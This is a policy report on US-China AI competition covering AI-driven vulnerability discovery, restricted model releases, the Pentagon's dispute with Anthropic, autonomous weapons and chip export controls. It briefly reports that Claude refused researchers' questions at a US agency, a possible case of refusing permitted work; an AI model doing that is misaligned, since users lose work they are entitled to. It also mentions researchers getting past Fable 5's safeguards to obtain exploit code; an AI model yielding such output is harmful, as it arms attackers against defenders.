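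By late 2026, AI was helping attackers more than it helped most organisations defend themselves, although the makers of the best-maintained software had gained a great deal from it. Whether attackers or defenders benefit more depends mainly on how quickly an organisation can repair its systems. Repair times within the United States differ by much more than the few months that separate American and Chinese models. A US lead in AI can give Apple or Mozilla extra time to fix its products, but it will not protect a water company that takes a year to install the fix.

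## What a head start is worth in cybersecurity

A country with better AI can be first to find flaws in its rival's software, but American and Chinese organisations use many of the same browsers, operating systems and open-source programs. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, Chinese users get the repair too. If the NSA keeps a Firefox flaw secret to spy on China, Americans remain exposed to anyone else who finds it.

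*The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* explains that in the early Cold War the Soviet Union used its own communications technology, so US codebreakers could break it without endangering American companies. The security expert Bruce Schneier favours defence, arguing in *Hacking Team, Computer Vulnerabilities, and the NSA* that a government can now either secure its own networks along with the ones it might want to attack, or leave both vulnerable.

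The choice is sometimes less stark. The United States loses little by keeping secret a flaw in a product that only Chinese organisations use, and China's drive for self-reliance will create more such products. A public fix also gives the most benefit to whoever installs it fastest.

Supremacy in cyberspace would mean that the United States could break into China's important systems and China could not do the same. Better AI models would not be enough, because American organisations would also have to repair their systems much faster than Chinese organisations repair theirs. At parity, each country might still get into some of the other's networks, but neither could use that access decisively.

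### Disclosing a flaw or keeping it

Someone who finds a software flaw can report it to the developer or keep it for spying and attack. The US government has used flaws offensively since at least the 1990s. For years the NSA's director decided which of the agency's discoveries to keep, and agencies had no process for sharing them with each other until 2010.

The White House's *Improving and Making the Vulnerability Equities Process Transparent is the Right Thing* (2017), by Rob Joyce, then its cybersecurity coordinator, describes the later system. Agencies submit newly discovered flaws that are not yet public. A review board, which includes the State and Commerce departments as well as the security agencies, weighs the interests of defence, intelligence and law enforcement, business, and foreign partners. It then either tells the developer about the flaw or withholds it for a time, and it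 regularly reconsiders any decision to withhold.

Joyce thought that disclosing every flaw would be "tantamount to unilateral disarmament", because adversaries would keep finding and using flaws. He also doubted that US disclosures would lead to fixes for the ones those adversaries were using.

Public figures on the results are old. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed over 91% of the flaws it reviewed, but a former White House official thought it had probably used many of them first, according to a Reuters report in Lincoln Daily News. The researcher Jason Healey estimated, with moderate confidence, that the agency was keeping only dozens of flaws (Fortune, 2016). Even a small stock can do great harm if it leaks. The Century Foundation describes how stolen NSA tools were used in two cyberattacks in 2017, WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals, and NotPetya, which spread from Ukraine.

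Let *G* be the value of the intelligence a government gains from a flaw, *D* the damage a rival could do with it, and *p* the chance that the rival finds or steals it before anyone repairs it. Keeping the flaw is worthwhile only if

G > pD.

If the damage would be five times the gain, *p* has to be below 20%. Joyce's argument assumes that *p* is low, but AI probably raises it, because laboratories with similar models can search the same code. Chinese models trail US ones by about four to seven months in cybersecurity, so a flaw that only the best US model can find today may not stay secret much longer than that.

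AI also leaves more of these decisions to private companies. The process Joyce described covers flaws the government discovers. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a month and could decide for themselves what to report.

### Restricted release

A laboratory can use its lead for defence by giving a new model to defenders before anyone else. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) describes an August 2026 letter in which AI companies called this period the "defenders' window". OpenAI took the same approach in September, when it announced a broad release of its Astra model but at first reserved the strongest cyber abilities for trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

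Trump had made restricted release part of federal policy on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It invites developers to join a voluntary scheme in which they give the government access to their most cyber-capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and choose those partners together with officials. If the government used all 30 days, a month of the head start would pass before software companies or hospitals could begin their own repairs.

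The order also set up a clearinghouse to find and check flaws, prevent duplicate scanning and decide which repairs come first. The Treasury hosts it under the name Gold Eagle, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Cybersecurity Dive suggests that Gold Eagle could push software companies to issue fixes faster and help operators protect industrial equipment that they cannot patch. The NSA's director helped form the clearinghouse, and the order does not bar the agency from using what it learns there for its own operations.

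### The access curbs of June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 was released to the public with strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners.

Three days later the government used export controls to ban all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either version. Anthropic complied by shutting everyone out, which it announced the same day in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls.

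The dispute began when Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model found several flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Fox Business reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release. Anthropic replied that every model it tested could produce the same code, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but if its tests were sound, the export controls only kept from China what Chinese models could already do.

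The ban did hinder defenders. It lasted 18 days, about 15% of a four-month lead, and foreign members of Glasswing were still waiting for Mythos 5 when it ended. Some of them maintain software that Americans also use, so locking them out slowed repairs that would have protected the United States. Anthropic also added a filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts harmless programming work more often than before.

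The government got some lasting benefits. Anthropic promised it earlier access to new models, faster warnings about misuse and computing power for joint research. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that officials had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

### Repairing systems before the lead runs out

Anthropic could switch off its models for every user at once but, as AISI points out, nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release. The defenders' head start therefore ends when an open-weight model becomes as capable as a restricted one.

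The head start over the Chinese state may end sooner, because state hackers could use a Chinese model before its public release or steal an American one. OpenAI and Anthropic are at or slightly below the third level of RAND's five-level security scale, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026). That is enough to stop ordinary attacks but not espionage by a foreign state.

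How much a head start is worth depends on how many systems defenders can repair before it ends. Suppose they repair half of the remaining vulnerable systems every *h* months. After a lead of *L* months, the share still exposed is

2^(−L/h).

| Time to repair half of what remains (h) | Exposed after a 4-month lead | After 7 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 25% | 9% | 2% |
| 6 months | 63% | 45% | 25% |

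For slow repairers, extending the lead from four months to seven cuts the exposed share from 63% to 45%. Keeping the four-month lead but repairing three times as fast cuts it to 25%. Slow repairers would need a 12-month lead to get the same result. The exposed share depends only on the ratio of the lead (*L*) to the repair time (*h*), so halving the repair time reduces it as much as doubling the lead.

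The open-source figures from Project Glasswing give a rough estimate of *h*. By 22 May, maintainers had repaired 14% of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. If the average report was three weeks old by then, *h* was about three months. If it was six weeks old, *h* was about six months. These estimates cover only the time taken to write repairs, which users still had to install.

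The formula underestimates how much old equipment stays exposed, because some of it will never get a repair. If a fifth of all systems are beyond repair, 40% are still exposed after four months and 27% after seven, even with *h* at two months. More time won't protect that fifth, which owners have to replace or disconnect.

A published patch can also end the defenders' head start on a flaw early, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Cybersecurity Dive reports that hackers can now use AI to build an exploit for a newly discovered flaw within minutes. Once the patch is out, the defenders' lead in AI matters less than how quickly users install it.

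### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Cryptography scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had discovered weaknesses in part of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. Because these weaknesses are mathematical, organisations will have to replace the affected algorithms instead of patching them. The US government has already approved replacements, called "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist future quantum computers. The companies say these standards do not share the weaknesses.

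The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to publish. They have not named the algorithms, disclosed their methods or given the exact dates of the discoveries. On 2 December the NSA called the findings, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat", but it and two other US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reports that a day later Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, confirmed that the discovery was new and "valid" and concerned algorithms in current use.

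Anthropic had been more open about findings that endangered nobody. In July it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. In late November it published a theoretical quantum attack on two post-quantum standards. The NCSC judged that it would need far more computing power than any realistic future machine could provide, according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*.

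The NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography and leave it to small teams that coordinate closely with the agency, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. The companies appear to be continuing their tests, Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) reports. They argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The two competitors found weaknesses separately, which supports their argument, though they have not said whether they found the same ones.

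A rival with the same finding might be able to read messages it had intercepted years earlier. The NSA says adversaries are already storing encrypted data for this purpose. New algorithms protect only future messages, so no lead can protect data a rival has already copied. If the weaknesses affect digital signatures, a rival might also be able to pass off malicious software as a genuine update. How practical these attacks are depends on details the companies are keeping secret, such as how much computing an attack needs.

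Secrecy hinders defenders less here than with an ordinary flaw. A software patch shows attackers where the flaw was, but a bank can adopt the post-quantum standards without revealing anything about the attack. The timing is also fortunate. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in July that there could be no better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the world was already replacing its older algorithms (quoted in Willison, 2026).

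The replacement will still take years in many places:

| Organisation or system | Deadline |
|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | First half of 2027 |
| Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company | 2027, previously 2029 |
| US federal government | 2030, previously 2035 |
| Highest-priority British systems | 2031 |
| All other British systems | 2035 |

WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems* gives the Cloudflare date, and Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns* gives the federal one. If a Chinese laboratory was seven months behind on 5 December, it could make the same discovery in early July 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic would just have finished replacing their algorithms by then, but the federal government might still have years to go. The seven-month estimate comes from tests of hacking,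 and the lag in mathematics could be quite different.

Whitehouse said that 70% of British internet traffic had post-quantum protection. If the unprotected 30% halved every year, about 20% of traffic would still be exposed after seven months.

### Whether the lead protects China or threatens it

The case that a US lead protects everyone is strongest when Americans publish the repairs. Mythos Preview helped Mozilla fix 271 flaws in Firefox, and Schneier (2026) observes in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* that attackers will never be able to use those flaws again. Chinese users are safer too, because American spies can't use them either. Chinese organisations can also adopt the post-quantum standards.

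Chinese officials cannot see which flaws the United States has kept, but they know that the US government heard about the cryptographic weaknesses before Chinese banks had any warning. The companies' statement contains no promise that US agencies will not exploit those weaknesses. Executive Order 14409 describes better cybersecurity as a way to enhance "our global AI dominance". China's minister of state security had called Mythos a danger months before the December announcement, and the secrecy since then has given him more reason to worry.

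So far there is much more public evidence of AI-discovered flaws being repaired than of US agencies using them in attacks. But agencies would keep such attacks secret, so this is weak evidence of how often they happen. The US lead may well have made Chinese users of Firefox safer, and also made China's government more nervous.

The United States could reduce the alarm by publishing how many AI-discovered flaws its agencies keep and for how long, or by naming the weak algorithms once its own important systems no longer use them. The NSA would lose some intelligence either way. Naming the algorithms too early would also help attackers target anyone still using them, so the faster American organisations finish their repairs, the sooner the government can safely be open with China.

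## How the two goals shape US defence strategy

Since 2024, official US documents have changed their goal from leadership in AI to dominance, or supremacy. The new goal has made the armed forces hurry. It does much less to explain how the government divides money between cyber attack and defence, which companies it buys from, or why it wants more autonomous weapons.

### The goal in the official documents

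In October 2024, President Joe Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI, *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. Its full title also includes "safety, security, and trustworthiness". The memorandum calls for "responsible speed" so that the US does not lose ground to "strategic competitors". This comes closest to the goal of a limited lead, but Biden did not specify how far ahead he wanted the US to stay.

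Trump's plan of July 2025 went much further. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), subtitled "Winning the Race", opens with his call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", which almost exactly matches the definition of supremacy. The opening mentions "global competitors" without naming China, but *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) described the aim as supremacy in a race with China. The plan directed the armed forces to "aggressively adopt AI" while keeping its use "secure and reliable", as DefenseScoop (2025) reported, and proposed a virtual proving ground for testing AI and autonomous systems.

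The National Security Strategy of November 2025 is harder to classify. In it, the administration rejected "the ill-fated concept of global domination" for the United States and promised to prevent other countries from dominating. But it wanted American technology and standards to lead the world in AI, and it hoped to deter a war over Taiwan by "preserving military overmatch". The strategy treated China largely as an economic competitor and discussed the Western Hemisphere before Asia.

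In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for his department, which the administration calls the Department of War. Under the strategy, the department is to become an "AI-first" force and accelerate "America's Military AI Dominance" (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth wrote of an "AI arms race" and referred to "adversaries" and "the enemy", but never named China. The national cyber strategy of March 2026 also aims for superiority in emerging technologies. It puts changing adversaries' behaviour, partly through offensive operations, ahead of protecting infrastructure.

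Dominance over unnamed adversaries is difficult to measure. Hegseth's strategy tracks how quickly units deploy AI and how much they use it. Those figures can show whether the department is speeding up, but not whether it is ahead of China or by how much.

The three goals would lead a planner to different choices:

| Decision | Supremacy | Limited lead | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed or testing | Field new models at once and fix them in use | Field quickly where months matter, and spend the rest of the lead on testing | Test thoroughly, but keep up well enough to avoid a surprise |
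| Cyber attack or defence | Pay for both, to get into China's systems and keep China out | Pay mainly for repairs, before China has the same tools | Pay for repairs and backup systems, with enough offence to retaliate |
| Private developers | Get the best models with no limits on their use | Keep several suppliers and get early access | Prefer systems that inspectors could check |
| Autonomous weapons | Use them wherever machines are faster than people | Use them where tests show they work | Keep people in charge of decisions that could start or widen a war |

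### Fielding speed and testing

Hegseth's policy on speed is what a planner seeking supremacy would choose. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well an AI system follows its makers' intentions. He wants the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, a target he calls "AI Model Parity", which does not refer to parity with China. He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law.

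The argument for this is that an army fights with the models it has fielded, whatever its country's laboratories have built. Suppose US models are *L* months ahead, US forces take *u* months to field a new one, and Chinese forces take *c* months. The US lead in the field is then

L + c − u.

If China took six months to field a model and US forces took 18 (both figures are invented), a six-month US lead in models would become a six-month lag in the field. Meeting Hegseth's 30-day target would put US forces 11 months ahead, while tripling the lead in models without fielding them faster would put them only six months ahead. Kahl and Mitre also found that US security agencies buy slowly, and slow buying can easily waste a lead of a few months.

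However, the formula counts a model as fielded once soldiers can log in to it. GenAI.mil, one of Hegseth's seven "pace-setting projects", offers commercial models to about three million military and civilian staff. Providing that access within 30 days is fairly easy, but redesigning how a brigade plans an attack takes much longer. Hegseth's strategy also calls for this kind of redesign and requires each service to appoint someone to work on it.

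Critics of hasty fielding reply that it creates new weaknesses. In the spring of 2026, US forces prepared to intercept and board a Chinese ship because an intelligence report suggested it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. A chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to a CNN report relayed by the Ukrainian site Irtafax. One of CNN's sources thought the mistake had nearly started a war. Nothing in the account shows that more testing would have prevented the error, but the case illustrates how much harm an ordinary chatbot mistake could do when it concerns a nuclear-armed rival.

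Frequent updates add to the risk. If each new version has a 2% chance of a serious flaw that quick testing would miss, the chance of at least one such flaw in 12 monthly versions is 22% (1 − 0.98^12). Longer tests that halved the chance per version would reduce this to 11%. But updates also repair old flaws, so keeping a model for years is risky too. Chinese hackers can also practise on the public version of a model that US forces are about to adopt.

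A planner who wanted a limited lead could introduce new models at different speeds for different uses. The planner could give staff new models for office work within 30 days, since a mistake in a draft budget does little harm, but test models that help choose what to strike for longer. Hegseth's 30-day target does not distinguish between uses.

### Cyber attack and defence

US Cyber Command, which conducts the military's operations in computer networks, sought superiority long before the current AI models existed. Its 2018 vision, *Achieve and Maintain Cyberspace Superiority*, introduced "persistent engagement", the practice of continuously confronting hostile hackers, often inside foreign networks, instead of waiting to retaliate after a serious attack. The command reasoned that many small intrusions, none bad enough to justify a war, could add up to a strategic loss.

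Superiority is narrower than supremacy. US military doctrine defines it as enough control of cyberspace to operate "at a given time and place" without prohibitive interference. A force could achieve that for one operation while China could still contest the next. Persistent engagement, however, is continuous, and Chinese officials see an American team inside their networks much as Americans see Volt Typhoon. A planner seeking parity would still hunt for intruders in American and allied networks but would put some Chinese systems off limits, such as those that control nuclear weapons.

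The command uses AI in both halves of its work. It is experimenting with frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to find flaws in adversaries' networks, and helping to repair flaws in critical US infrastructure, according to The Business Times' *Trump proposes ‘AI Force’ amid rogue-agent fears but rejects new regulations*.

US spending has favoured cyber attack over defence. Hegseth's strategy draws on the One Big Beautiful Bill, a tax and spending law of July 2025. The law included $1 billion for offensive cyber operations by Indo-Pacific Command, which would lead US forces in a war with China, and $250 million for AI work at Cyber Command. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian body that helps companies and local governments protect their networks, has lost much of its staff. The Business Times attributes the cuts partly to the agency's vouching for the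 2020 election, which Trump says he won.

None of the three goals requires those cuts, since even supremacy in cyberspace depends on fast repairs at home. Trump's Gold Eagle clearinghouse may replace part of what the civilian agency did, but small organisations would still need help installing the repairs.

### Private developers and the Anthropic dispute

The US armed forces do not build frontier models, so they depend on companies that can set conditions on how the models are used. In his January strategy, Hegseth ordered officials to put the words "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

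Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws its timeline from a court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the new wording, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth declared the use of Claude in his department's systems "a significant supply chain risk", which let the department bar contractors from using Claude too. Three days later his chief information officer ordered all Anthropic products removed within 180 days. The military had already used Claude in classified systems and reportedly in the January raid that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

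Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws, one concerning sabotage by an "adversary" and the other covering risks from "any person". In August a federal court in California found that the first law did not permit the designation and that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. The majority held that the cause was Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and had nothing to do with its public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

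The department's best argument was that it could not rely on Claude. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms. A commander cannot depend on a model that may refuse in the middle of a battle, and the department feared that lives would be lost. But refusals come from training, so a contract that allows any lawful use does not by itself prevent them, and any supplier's model could refuse. Anthropic's supporters can also point out that the company had resolved the refusals the court cited, and that the department dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government version of Claude after delivery.

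A planner seeking supremacy would want the best models and complete freedom to use them. When Hegseth could not get both from Anthropic, he prioritised freedom of use. He probably lost little capability, because OpenAI and Google also make leading models, but he had fewer suppliers. A planner who wanted a limited lead would probably have kept Claude for work that neither restriction affected, such as finding software flaws. Cyber Command was still experimenting with Mythos in September, shortly before the department's 30 September deadline for ending all work with Anthropic.

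In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

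### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further action by a person. US policy, set out in Directive 3000.09, neither bans such weapons nor requires a "human in the loop" for each attack. In War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), a former official whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023 complains that many people in the department believe otherwise and hold back unnecessarily. The directive requires senior officials to review some kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development and again before use. Commanders must also be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

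These reviews suit a planner who wants a limited lead, since they allow autonomy once officials are satisfied that it works. But they are required by a departmental directive, not a law, so Hegseth's board could presumably waive them. Bessent has said that Trump and Xi both want a human involved in any major military operation, but that would not necessarily prevent a waiver, because a person who launches a swarm of drones and then leaves it alone is involved in some sense.

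The department is also developing software that lets one person direct many unmanned vehicles at once. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* describes a prize competition for the software, worth up to $100 million. Operators would give orders in plain language, and the department says they would remain at the centre of operations. If one operator supervised 30 drones and each needed a decision every ten minutes, the operator would have 20 seconds for each. With enough drones, the operator would have too little time to judge a decision before approving it.

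On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together under a four-star officer. It would join 11 existing combatant commands, each responsible for a region or a type of task. In a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon set a target of initial operations by 1 October 2027 and promised Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Army is also setting up its own command for autonomous systems.

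The official reasons for the command are mostly about cost and the war in Ukraine. Drones account for about 70% of Russian casualties, by one estimate in The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Hegseth argues in his memo that cheap, precise weapons now threaten expensive aircraft, ships and vehicles, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026). The command's approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange", or making the enemy spend more than the United States. The US LUCAS attack drone costs $20,000 to $50,000. At the $35,000 midpoint, an enemy that fired a $1 million missile at each drone would spend about 29 times as much as the United States.

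Jamming is another reason for autonomy, because a drone that can finish its mission alone still works when the enemy cuts its radio link. Fielding such drones requires factories, not a better frontier model than China's, and China makes most of the world's commercial drones.

The administration wants $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare, but the money depends on a special budget bill, according to the Russian site Newsinfo. The sum is about 3.6% of Trump's $1.5 trillion defence request for 2027. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that by December the budget bill appeared to have reached a dead end and support in Congress for the autonomous warfare command looked doubtful.

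Trump can create the command without Congress, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and the special budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may need a new law, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command with weaker buying powers. Mark Cancian of the Center for Strategic and International Studies expects friction with the existing services because "drone" covers everything from a $500 quadcopter to a $150 million reconnaissance aircraft, Newsinfo reports.

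### Whether the race drives these choices

Competition with China does not seem to be the only driver of US defence policy, because the government has sometimes pursued other aims even when they conflicted with winning. It cut the staff of its civilian cyber agency, partly because of a quarrel about an election, while China was breaking into American networks. It excluded one of its best AI suppliers over a contract term. Hegseth put the order for "any lawful use" under a heading that rejects "utopian idealism", next to a passage against diversity policies, which suggests domestic politics also mattered.

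The US would have reason for the new drone command even if China had no frontier models, because Russia and Ukraine have shown that cheap drones can destroy expensive equipment. The AI race with China may still help Hegseth get money and attention for the reform.

The framing seems to influence speed the most. Accepting imperfect alignment to move faster makes sense only if delay is very dangerous, and delay is dangerous mainly because a rival might get ahead. But Hegseth had another motive for speed, because he regards slow purchasing and paperwork as failings in themselves. The 2021 commission, which wanted reform to compete with China, held the same view.

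Trump's AI Force is the clearest example of an initiative announced before its purpose was defined. On 19 September he wrote that he was forming it "much like I did Space Force", and that the United States was leading China and would keep doing so, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump announces 'AI Force' and 'AI czar' to oversee sector*. He did not make clear whether it would be military or civilian. Klippenstein's *Trump Announces New “AI Force”* (2026) describes officials and companies rushing to define it in ways that benefit them.

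In October it became the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, with 120 days to write a report. The Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office, with a mission to ensure "decisive military superiority across every domain", but its existing programmes did not change, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

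The task force's agenda is more cautious than its origins. It will study risks to banks, power supplies and water, and whether the law should require laboratories to report security breaches and hacking incidents to the government, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. It will also examine the danger of excessive regulation. A planner who wanted to use a limited lead to make AI safer would want much the same issues studied.

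## Export controls on chips, computing power and models

The United States restricts the chips that Chinese companies can buy because chips largely determine how much AI those companies can build and run. Chinese factories make only a small fraction of the AI chips the country wants, so restricting foreign chips limits China's total compute. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* therefore treats the controls as AI policy carried out through semiconductors.

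A laboratory that is short of computing power struggles to train models, run them for customers and do research. Training a frontier model ties up thousands of linked chips for weeks or months. CSIS puts the number for GPT-4 at about 25,000 in 2023 and cites experts who think a frontier model could need millions by 2030. Running the finished model takes more chips, because every answer requires computing, and researchers need chips for their experiments. These uses compete for the same hardware, so a company that trains a bigger model has less left for its customers and researchers.

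### "As large of a lead as possible"

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced a change in the purpose of the controls. The United States had followed a "sliding scale" that kept it only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, said that this approach was out of date and that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. He also cited the sanctions on Russia as proof that export controls could wear down an adversary's forces over time.

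The sliding scale kept the American lead limited, because the generation of chips that China could buy moved up whenever American companies brought out a new one. Sullivan's formula sets no upper limit on the lead, which puts it close to supremacy. A fixed limit on performance serves that goal without any new rules, because the lead grows as American companies release faster chips that China can't buy. Nvidia's H100 scores 15,832 on the government's scale of chip performance, and its newer B300 scores 54,000, which is 3.4 times as much.

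On 7 October 2022, three weeks after the speech, the Commerce Department imposed controls on advanced AI chips, computers that contain them and equipment for making them (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The first rule from the bureau (BIS), which grants export licences, covered chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia designed versions for China with slower connections.

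BIS closed that gap in October 2023. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the agency dropped connection speed as a criterion and added performance density, which is processing power relative to chip size. It also extended the licence requirements to 43 countries to stop companies from passing chips on to China.

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to control AI chips worldwide through its AI Diffusion Rule, which put countries into three groups. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares this system to wartime rationing. A group of close allies had almost unrestricted access, dozens of other countries, such as India and Poland, had national quotas, and China and other arms-embargoed countries had no access. The rule also required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed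 models, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and BIS formally rescinded the rule, including its control on model weights, in November 2026. The government can still restrict particular models, as it did in June 2026 when it barred foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

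### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped its sale by requiring a licence, but in July it said it would grant licences. Nvidia then agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the chip in China. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it.

Trump went further in December 2025 by allowing Nvidia to sell China the H200, which the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, rated almost six times as powerful as the H20. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials would review applications to export such chips there case by case instead of presuming they should refuse. An exporter had to certify that the sale would not delay any American customer's order, and an independent US laboratory had to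 test the chips. Total shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of what American customers had received.

That last condition resembles a limited lead expressed as a ratio, because American customers would always have at least twice as many chips of a given model. But it applies to each product separately and does not limit the total. The Institute for Progress estimated that the rule could allow exports of up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power of China's own production for the year.

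China's government let in very few of Nvidia's H200 chips. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August but had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November. By then, Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in one quarter. On 17 November, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping them but gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

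### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them. Data centres in Malaysia and other countries bought Nvidia chips legally and sold computing time over the internet to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips supplied about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026, and about a third of the compute in clusters large enough to train frontier models. These figures are rough, and in April ChinaTalk had put the overall share at more than a third.

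The new rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. It is meant to stop companies from getting round the limits on physical shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The announcement also states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, which is unusual and suggests disagreement inside the government.

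The rule's main provision is a worldwide end-use control, under which the need for a licence depends on what the buyer will do with the goods. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows gives, or will give, companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" (TPP). Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies count as Chinese.

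A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing the threshold by that rating gives

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 chips.

National Law Review (2026) did the same for other chips:

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
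|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

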